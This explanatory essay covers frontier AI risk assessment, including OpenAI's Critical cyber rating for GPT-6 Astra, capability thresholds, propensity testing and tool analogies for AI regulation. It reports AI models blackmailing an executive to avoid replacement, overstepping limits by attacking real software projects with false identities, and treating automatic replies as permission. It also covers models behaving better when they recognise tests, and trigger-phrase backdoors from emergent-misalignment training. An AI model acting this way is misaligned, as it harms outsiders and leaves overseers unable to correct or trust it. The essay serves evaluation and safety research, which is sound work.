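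The EU's AI Act has a legal category for general-purpose models with systemic risk. In Vanschoren's summary, the Act defines this as risk with a significant impact because of a model's reach or its actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. A model falls into the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission can also add a model that it considers equivalent in capability or impact. Because the definition is relative, the threshold rises whenever the best models improve, even though a model is no less capable of harm after a competitor overtakes it.

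The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. For a typical language model, engineers estimate this number by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion such values, trained on 17 trillion fragments, would just exceed the threshold. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption.

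### GPT-6 Astra crosses the Critical threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest level for the first time. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then unreleased. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September. Two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls its most capable broadly deployed model.

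Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data contained information about the test, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two "zero-days", flaws that the software's maintainers didn't yet know about. Working with experts, Astra also built an attack that broke out of a well-defended browser when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

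This is strong evidence of skill, partly because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. It less clearly meets the threshold as worded, which refers to *many* well-defended critical systems. OpenAI's published examples come from browsers and an operating system, so the designation relies on the company's judgement that the skill carries over to other software. If that judgement is wrong, the result would be unnecessary safeguards, which seems a reasonable way to err.

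The designation describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, but most users have more limited access. OpenAI measured the published results with the access it gives approved defenders, and it planned to offer the most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters back up these refusals, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

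The threshold led to delays and new controls, but not to a complete halt. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to stop further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, before it had confirmed the designation. Some of the delay was also due to a two-week pause in certain training after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company applied its own threshold and decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership can reject them.

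A second model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, reached the same level in November. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released it only to a small group of vetted customers. The company reported that the model had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating but very different rules about who may use them, so the rating alone doesn't determine access.

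### Rewriting the framework

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would change the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and to take more account of the environments in which models operate. The Hugging Face incident had shown that safeguards that depend on a capability estimate can fail when the estimate is too low. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do.

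OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. Reviewers ask whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

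OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a third version of the framework itself by the end of November. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

### Can a dangerous skill also protect people?

Critics of capability thresholds point out that the same skill can be used for good or harm. Astra's two zero-days could have helped a thief, but OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. It also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. Defenders can reply that crossing a threshold needn't lead to a ban. The developer can use it to judge how much harm is possible and therefore how carefully to choose who gets access.

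An AI system's score for finding software flaws doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from the skill. That depends partly on how quickly people install fixes, and a hospital with old equipment may take months.

### Compute and other stand-ins for ability

A different criticism of the EU's figure of 10²⁵ operations is that it measures only an input, computing power. Developers can build a more capable model with the same computing power by using better data or training methods, or by training a small model on a large one's answers. In April 2025 OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training. A model can also improve after training if its operator gives it better tools or more time to work on each answer.

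A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and a regulator can check it without designing a virology test. It works best for deciding which models to examine more closely. Vanschoren proposes adding tests of specific harmful behaviour to capability tests and reserving the costly ones for models that cross a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields.

Pachocki has proposed a measure closer to ability. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower when the model predicts better. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the models gave the correct next fragment of text a typical probability of 37% and 40%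 respectively. A later model at 0.76, or 47%, began solving open mathematical problems, and Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

The proposal would let developers set a limit before they know exactly which dangerous skill lies beyond it. But Pachocki himself acknowledges serious weaknesses. He notes that companies use different test data, that perplexity doesn't translate directly into success at particular tasks, and that written-out reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. The 10²⁵ figure has the last weakness too, so switching from one measure to the other wouldn't fix it.

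### From a test score to real harm

A high score on a test doesn't show that anyone could use the model to cause harm. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. The difference is large in biology, because someone has to carry out the laboratory work. A model that answers written questions like an expert may be of little use to a beginner who keeps contaminating the samples.

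Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

The result counts against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist, but it doesn't show that the models were useless. The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, far too few to detect a moderate effect. The group with language models did better in four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the success rate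 by about 1.4, but the data were compatible with anything from a reduction of a quarter to a rate more than two and a half times as high.

The trial also covered only novices, so it provides no evidence about the experts in OpenAI's Critical threshold, who already have the manual skills and might need help only with the design. Its result cannot be applied to cyberattacks either, because there a model with a code interpreter can do the work itself and a test can be much closer to a real attack.

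The age of the models is a more serious limit. The participants worked in the laboratory between June and August 2025, so the models they used were more than six months old when the results came out and about a year older than GPT-6 Astra. A new trial would have the same delay, because people take weeks to learn laboratory work however quickly the models improve.

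## Measuring what the system tends to do

An agent that skips delivery checks can be as skilled as one that makes them, so a capability test could give both the same score. The company therefore has to watch what its agent does with an ordinary invoice when nobody has reminded it to check.

A model's tendencies are better measured by an average than by its best result, because the harm from a tendency depends on how often the model acts on it. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tested a coding model's hacking skill by giving it ten attempts at each challenge and counting the challenge as solved if any attempt worked. For the model's tendencies, Meta reported averages under the settings it expected people to use.

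### Fragile glass

Philosophers often use a fragile glass to explain dispositions. A glass can be fragile for a hundred years without breaking, so its fragility seems to consist in what would happen if someone struck it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this the simple conditional analysis. It holds that a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. For the invoice agent, the stimulus might be an invoice for goods that haven't arrived, and the response a payment.

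Lewis credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting the analysis. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) retells Martin's example of a live wire connected to a machine called an "electro-fink", which cuts the power whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, but no current would flow if anyone touched it. A machine that did the opposite could make a dead wire live at the moment of contact, so current would flow.

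Something can also mask a disposition without removing it. A glass wrapped in thick packing may survive a fall, but the glass is as fragile as before.

Lewis proposed a repair, which *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* presents in simplified form. The object must have some internal property that would produce the response if the stimulus occurred and the object kept that property. If a sorcerer would turn a fragile glass into a sturdy one just before anybody struck it, the glass still counts as fragile, because it would break if it were struck and kept its present structure. The repair doesn't help with the packed glass, which keeps its structure when struck and still doesn't break.

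AI systems can have the same problems. A filter that blocks bad payments masks the agent's habit, which will reappear if somebody removes the filter. If the company's software switched to a more cautious model whenever an invoice looked suspicious, the system would resemble the sorcerer's glass, since the habit would disappear just when it was about to take effect.

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test is more like the packed glass. The test keeps the model's habit of skipping the check from showing, but it doesn't change the model's weights, which are the best candidate for the internal property in Lewis's repair. One could also say the model has a narrower disposition, to skip the check when nothing suggests a test.

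Stating the circumstances precisely matters more than choosing between these descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is hard even for fragility, since it is unclear whether twisting or shaking a glass should count as well as striking it. "The agent skips checks" is too vague to test. A tester could instead measure how often the agent pays for undelivered goods when it can see the warehouse records, its instructions don't mention checking, and nothing suggests it is being tested, which is the hardest condition to arrange.

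### Too little and too much

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* offers a mathematical account of how tendencies differ from abilities. It starts from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The usual formula for the probability of a correct answer is:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and the chance of success always rises with ability.

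More of a tendency doesn't always help. An invoice agent that is too trusting pays for goods that never arrived, while one that is too suspicious leaves valid bills unpaid. The paper therefore gives each question a band, with a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and uses θ for the strength of the tendency. Its basic formula multiplies a curve that rises around the lower limit by one that falls around the upper limit:

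P = σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

In this form, even a model in the exact middle of the band never reaches a probability of 1, and it does worse the narrower the band is. The final version corrects this:

P = σ(a′(θ − L)) × σ(a′(U − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here r is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is a slope that gets steeper as the band narrows. The division makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle, and the steeper slope keeps it close to one half at the limits.

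In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model would take the $10, while a reckless one would try for the $500. The paper sets the band from −3 to 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean greater risk aversion.

If the basic slope a is 1, then r is 2 and a′ is about 1.65. For a model with risk aversion 0, the two curves give 0.993 and 0.839, and their product is 0.833. Dividing by σ(3.30)², or 0.930, gives a probability of 0.90. The table compares this question with an ordinary test of ability.

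| θ | Chance of success when θ is an ability and the difficulty is 0 | Chance of success when θ is risk aversion and the band is −3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

As the upper limit approaches infinity, the second formula becomes the first, so, mathematically, an ability is a tendency that a model can't have too much of. "Success" in both formulas means giving the answer that the question's designer wanted. A safety tester would have to define it differently, for example as finishing a task without exceeding the model's permissions.

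The researchers tested the formula on four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, avoiding company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They generated about 250 multiple-choice questions for each and kept them easy, so that a lack of skill would rarely explain a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 estimated the band for each question from a written scoring guide. Twelve models then answered the questions with no special instructions and with seven sets of instructions, which ranged from encouraging a strong bias one way to encouraging a strong bias the other. The researchers estimated each model's θ as the value that made its right and wrong answers most likely.

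Without special instructions, the models differed widely. Llama 3.2 had a risk aversion of −2.79, which is close to reckless, while a small DeepSeek model's was 1.10. If the slope is 1 as before, the formula predicts that Llama would answer the question about the three gambles correctly 63% of the time and the DeepSeek model 49%, and that their mistakes would have opposite causes. Most models also followed special instructions closely when given them, so a measured tendency belongs to a model together with its prompt.

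The researchers also tested whether tendencies help predict success on other questions. They took 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, and trained a program to predict which ones a model would get right. When the program knew only which abilities each question required, it ranked a random success above a random failure 67–69% of the time. Adding the band for answering beyond one's knowledge raised this only to 69–70%. On six existing benchmarks, adding tendencies improved the figure by only about two percentage points when the program had not seen the benchmark, and by almost nothing when it had. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more in long tasks that agents carry out, but they didn't test any.

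In October 2026, Romero and colleagues published a set of propensity tests that extends this method to 8,376 questions. In one question about cooperation, two systems are each supposed to process 50 files. An overly cooperative system would process 90 to spare its partner work, and might crash.

GPT-4o wrote each question to target a band, and GPT-5.1 then estimated the band without seeing the target. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both limits differed by at most one level for 83.2%. This is only moderate agreement on a seven-level scale, and agreement between two language models that used the same scoring guides doesn't show that the bands are right. Romero and colleagues didn't use the questions to measure any AI system, so it remains open whether a model's score for "need for power" would predict what it does with a bank account.

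### Changing behaviour without adding skill

A small amount of training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on very different subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none.

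Betley and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for the same kind of insecure code for a computer security class. That model didn't become hostile, so bad code alone can't explain the result. The hostility seems to have depended on the assistant harming an unsuspecting user. In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only if the request contained a particular phrase. That model gave hostile answers mainly when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could easily have found nothing wrong.

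Other researchers have found the same effect with other training data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They found the effect even in models with only half a billion adjustable values. When Betley and colleagues repeated their experiment with the newer GPT-4.1, their rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%. The effect may be fairly easy to reverse, since researchers at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely removed it.

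GPT-4o could already write insecure code and hostile sentences, so the training mainly changed what it was inclined to write. The percentages apply only to the questions the researchers chose, and don't show how often such a model would cause trouble in ordinary use. Even so, the company in the invoice example would be unwise to test its retrained agent only on delivery checks, because the contractor's rewards for speed may also have changed how the agent handles confidential data.

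Models from different developers can also have similar skills but behave differently. In Meta's tests, its coding model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 11. Meta's preliminary tests of undesirable tendencies found that gpt-oss-120b showed them at a substantially lower rate than Meta's model.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models almost never attempted blackmail when there was no plan to replace them and their goal didn't conflict with the company's. Explicit instructions against such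 behaviour reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

Any of these models could write a threatening email, so the rates mostly reflect tendencies. But Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and it knew of no such case in real use. A model with a 96% rate here could still have a tiny rate in an ordinary office, where it would seldom find both an executive's secrets and plans for its own replacement in the same inbox.

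Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed almost none of this behaviour in similar scenarios. Better training may be the reason, but the model may also have recognised the scenarios as tests. People had discussed the blackmail scenario widely online by then, and Anthropic found that the model could often tell when it was being tested.

### Unrequested attacks in AISI's tests

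The UK's AISI has since measured unrequested behaviour on the live internet, though it didn't intend to. In July 2026 it ran a routine test in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

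Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 21% figure may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack by itself.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. A mistake in some prompts also made the task appear impossible to solve within its intended limits. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and couldn't use the open internet. These conditions explain only part of the behaviour, since in some runs agents attacked outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task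 properly.

Anthropic later replayed the incident from one point in the record. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions. This comparison is fairer than the original one because each model started from the same situation. But the 83% rate applies only from that point onwards, and most runs with Mythos 5 never led to an attack.

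After the incident, AISI built a simulation to look for the same behaviour in other models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, written by a language model, in which an agent had already failed at a hacking task and seemed to have internet access. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so the agent couldn't reach anything real. The researchers ran each scenario five times, again with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

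GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. The true rates in the simulation might be higher, because some agents were stuck at an earlier stage when their time ran out.

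The rates don't show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on what kinds of situation were likely to produce it. OpenAI's filters would probably also have blocked much of the behaviour. The comparison between models is more informative, since it shows that Astra was more inclined than its predecessor to attack outsiders under these conditions.

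### How much the scenario matters

In OpenAI's own tests, the two models rank the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office tasks.

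One possible explanation is that Astra respects clear limits but exploits vague ones. AISI's standard instructions listed the networks that the agent could attack but didn't say that everything else was forbidden. Souly and colleagues added a sentence stating this to the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. Runs with attacks on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The added sentence made more difference than the choice of model did in the main test. But this explanation doesn't account for the four remaining runs, and OpenAI's tests may have differed from AISI's in other ways.

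In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply it received was an automatic message telling it to go ahead and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this message as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra might be safer than either of them at a company that answers such requests properly, but more dangerous at one that leaves it running overnight with automatic replies.

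An assessor should therefore report a rate together with the instructions, tools and replies the model received. It also helps to change one of these at a time. For the invoice agent, a tester could compare runs with and without a rule about delivery checks, then runs with and without a manager answering the agent's questions. If the agent misbehaves only without the rule, the company can easily fix the problem by adding it, though it should still expect occasional failures.

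### Models that recognise a test

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the models o3 and o4-mini to follow rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. Across 26 tests, the rate of these covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested.

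The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers altered the reasoning to make such remarks more or less common. Covert actions became rarer when there were more of these remarks and more frequent when there were fewer. The training may well have improved the models' behaviour, but some of the measured improvement came from the models recognising that they were being tested.

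The blackmail experiment also suggests that a model's behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it stated that the scenario was a test. This is weaker evidence than the Apollo and OpenAI experiment, because Anthropic didn't control what the model believed, so something else in a run could have influenced both the statement and the behaviour.

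Recognizing a hacking test could have the opposite effect, because a model that takes its targets for simulations may see no harm in attacking them. Souly and colleagues believe this may have driven some of Astra's attacks. If so, the measured rates would overstate how often Astra would attack targets it thought were real.

AISI's work on Mythos 5 shows why a model's own statements aren't enough to establish what it tends to do. The researchers gave the model a summary of its earlier actions and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate didn't fall. When asked whether the attack would do harm, the model often agreed that it would and then went ahead. In its reasoning, it mistook real targets for simulated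 ones, but never the reverse.

Honest confusion should produce errors in both directions, so the one-sided errors suggest that the belief in a simulation was at least partly an excuse for continuing with the task. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning". If the belief was an excuse, a more realistic test wouldn't have made Mythos 5 behave better. It would also mean that testers can't simply discard every run in which a model mentions a simulation, because they might discard the behaviour they are looking for. OpenAI likewise concluded from its tests of Astra that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's written reasoning.

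Testers could use records of real work, with private information removed, instead of invented scenarios. They could also compare behaviour in tests with behaviour after release. These methods make it harder for a model to recognise a test, but they offer fewer chances to see what it does in an emergency, since emergencies are rare in real work.

### Rates too low to see

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare habit. Suppose the invoice agent handles 1,000 test invoices without once skipping a check. As with the model that failed all 20 attempts at a task, the highest rate p still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ equals 5%:

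p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

Despite its perfect test result, the agent might therefore skip the check for as many as 0.3% of invoices, or 300 a year if it handles 100,000. For large numbers of runs, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A thousand near-copies of one easy invoice would be much weaker evidence.

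The acceptable rate depends on what the agent can reach. A company might accept 300 skipped checks if each payment is at most 50 euros, but not if a single payment could bankrupt it. For an agent that could damage a hospital's network, a test of 1,000 runs would be far too small.

Testers can study rare behaviour by starting runs close to the moment of decision, as Anthropic did when it replayed the Mythos 5 incident. If one run in 1,000 reached such a moment and the model attacked in 83% of those cases, the overall rate would be about 0.08%. An ordinary test of 1,000 runs would have a 44% chance of showing no attacks, whereas a few dozen replays from that point would quickly reveal the tendency. The testers would still have to estimate how often such moments arise in real use.

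Replays also depend on knowing which moments to study, and Anthropic knew only because an agent had already attacked somebody. AISI values records of earlier incidents for this reason. But Help Net Security reports that AISI considers it an urgent and unsolved problem to detect failures that no earlier model has shown.

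## Testing the comparison with tools and dual-use goods

Few of the people who argue about AI laws have run tests like AISI's. They more often compare AI with something familiar, such as a knife, an electric motor or enriched uranium. Anyone who accepts such a comparison also accepts, often without noticing, a view of where the danger lies and what the law should restrict. Four questions help to bring that view into the open:

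- Where would the hazard lie if the comparison were right?
- Who would supply the purpose?
- What would it make sense to restrict?
- Which facts about an AI system would make the comparison misleading?

For three common comparisons, the short answers are:

| | Knife or gun | Electric motor | Pathogen or enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the hazard lies | In the person who holds it | In the product that someone builds around it | In the material |
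| Who supplies the purpose | The person who holds it | The firm that builds the product, and its customers | Whoever obtains the material |
| What to restrict | Harmful acts and, for guns, ownership | Dangerous products | Possession, sale, export and some research |
| Misleading if | The system does harmful things nobody asked for, or its design makes some harms much easier | The same skill is dangerous in many products, or nobody oversees the product | People can copy the system cheaply, or nobody can separate its dangerous skills from its useful ones |

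Suppose an employee tells the company's invoice agent to pay a firm that the employee secretly owns. Someone who thinks of AI as a knife will investigate the employee. Someone who thinks of it as a motor will examine the payment system the company built around the model. Someone who thinks of it as uranium will ask whether the company should have had the model at all. That question makes little sense here, because the employee could commit the same fraud with any software that sends payments.

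### Are knives and guns neutral?

The comparison with a knife depends on the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that only the uses of a technology are good or bad, not the technology itself. One person may use a knife to murder somebody, and another to peel fruit for a starving child. *On Guns and other Devices* claims that most people think of technology this way, giving as an example the US National Rifle Association's argument that "Guns don't kill people, people kill people."

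Philosophers of technology mostly reject the thesis. Heyndels notes that explicit defences of it are hard to find, with the clear exception of Joseph Pitt's *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). For Pitt, a value is something that people endorse and that moves them to act, and an object can't endorse anything. He asks where a bridge's values would be, since an inspector would find only materials such as stone and paving. He accepts that designers' values influence their choices, but argues that so many people with so many aims contribute to an object that saying it "embodies" their values would tell us almost nothing about it.

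Langdon Winner gave the best-known argument for the opposite view in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He described low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly ordered so that buses couldn't pass under them. Poor and Black residents, who relied more on buses, would have found it harder to reach the beach. If so, the bridges kept a policy of exclusion in effect long after Moses left office.

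Historians dispute the story. The authorities banned buses from the parkways anyway, and the title of a 1999 paper by Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, which Pitt cites, counts Winner's bridges among "urban legends". Winner's less controversial example was that many buildings and buses shut out disabled people, mostly because their designers never thought about them. Steps, for instance, keep out wheelchair users whether or not the architect meant them to.

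Bruno Latour argued in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) that when someone kills with a gun, the action belongs to the person and the gun together, and that it is a mistake to look for the cause in either alone. He therefore rejected both the slogan that guns kill people and the slogan that people do. In his account, a person and a gun both change when the person picks up the gun. An angry person who meant only to hurt somebody, for example, may decide to kill once they have a gun in hand.

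Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), accepts Pitt's challenge to show that talk of values in technology is more than a figure of speech. He argues that researchers can identify such values by studying an object's material properties, and that the values matter because objects last. A design can keep helping some people and obstructing others after everyone who chose it has died. Miller concludes that engineers have moral reasons not to develop some things. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, also criticise Pitt and recommend Value Sensitive Design, in which designers consider moral values while they build.

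Pitt could reply that these are effects of objects, not values in them. An assessor doesn't have to settle that question. Even if guns are morally neutral, they make it easier to kill quickly and from a distance, as an essay published by the IEET, a think tank on new technologies, points out in similar terms. Someone could agree with Pitt and still want the state to license guns but not kitchen knives, because a morally neutral object is not necessarily equally safe in everyone's hands.

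AI also differs from a knife because training can give a model habits that neither its developer nor its user chose, as Betley and colleagues' experiments with insecure code showed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has compared AI to a knife that decides for itself whom to cut, and other writers prefer comparisons with animals or employees. The knife is still a reasonable comparison for a model that only fills in the payment orders its user dictates.

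### Ng's motor and the argument behind it

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024) makes a more careful version of the tool analogy using an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made the motor's manufacturer liable for the bomb, the manufacturer would have to close or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose the blenders and dialysis machines too. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. Ng concludes that safety is a property of applications and that governments should regulate those, not the technology inside them.

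Ng credits this idea to two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They had argued a few months earlier, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), that a model can lack the information it needs to recognize misuse. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment, may contain only a polite reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the web page or file, which the criminal needn't show to the model that writes the email. The model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all.

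The same problem arises with disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material on social media caused 50 times as much vaccine hesitancy as false material. A propagandist could ask an honest model for accurate news summaries, then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to operate where attackers use the output, as email providers' filters already do.

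Their claim is narrower than Ng's summary of it. It mainly concerns misuse, and they consider it weaker for accidents, bias and prompt injection. Even for misuse they allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. They still think a developer may reasonably block all nudes, since this restricts users much less than a ban on emails would.

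Narayanan and Kapoor still want outside testers to find out what attackers could do with the newest models, so that others can prepare. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. With the exceptions included, Narayanan and Kapoor's position is not very far from Cullen's, although they would put much more of the effort outside the model.

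### Capability and power

A year later Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they separate "intelligence" into capability and power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, which even a very capable model may lack.

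Kapoor made the same point in a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, arguing that even capable systems gain power in the real world only through the choices of people and institutions. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. A president is powerful because people regard the government as legitimate, and would lose most of that power on leaving office while remaining just as intelligent.

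This distinction is close to the one between a system's capabilities and its reach. It works less well when capability itself gives a model power, as when the model is skilled enough to break into systems nobody gave it access to.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment is some evidence against this, but the sums were tiny, so the prediction may still hold for larger sacrifices.

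Narayanan and Kapoor also claim, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This claim is harder to defend as it stands, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) suggests a way to rescue it, which is to count a model as deployed whenever somebody connects it to outside systems, even during training. On that definition, the Hugging Face attack did follow a deployment, but a regulator who inspected only finished products would still have missed it.

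### The fight over SB 1047

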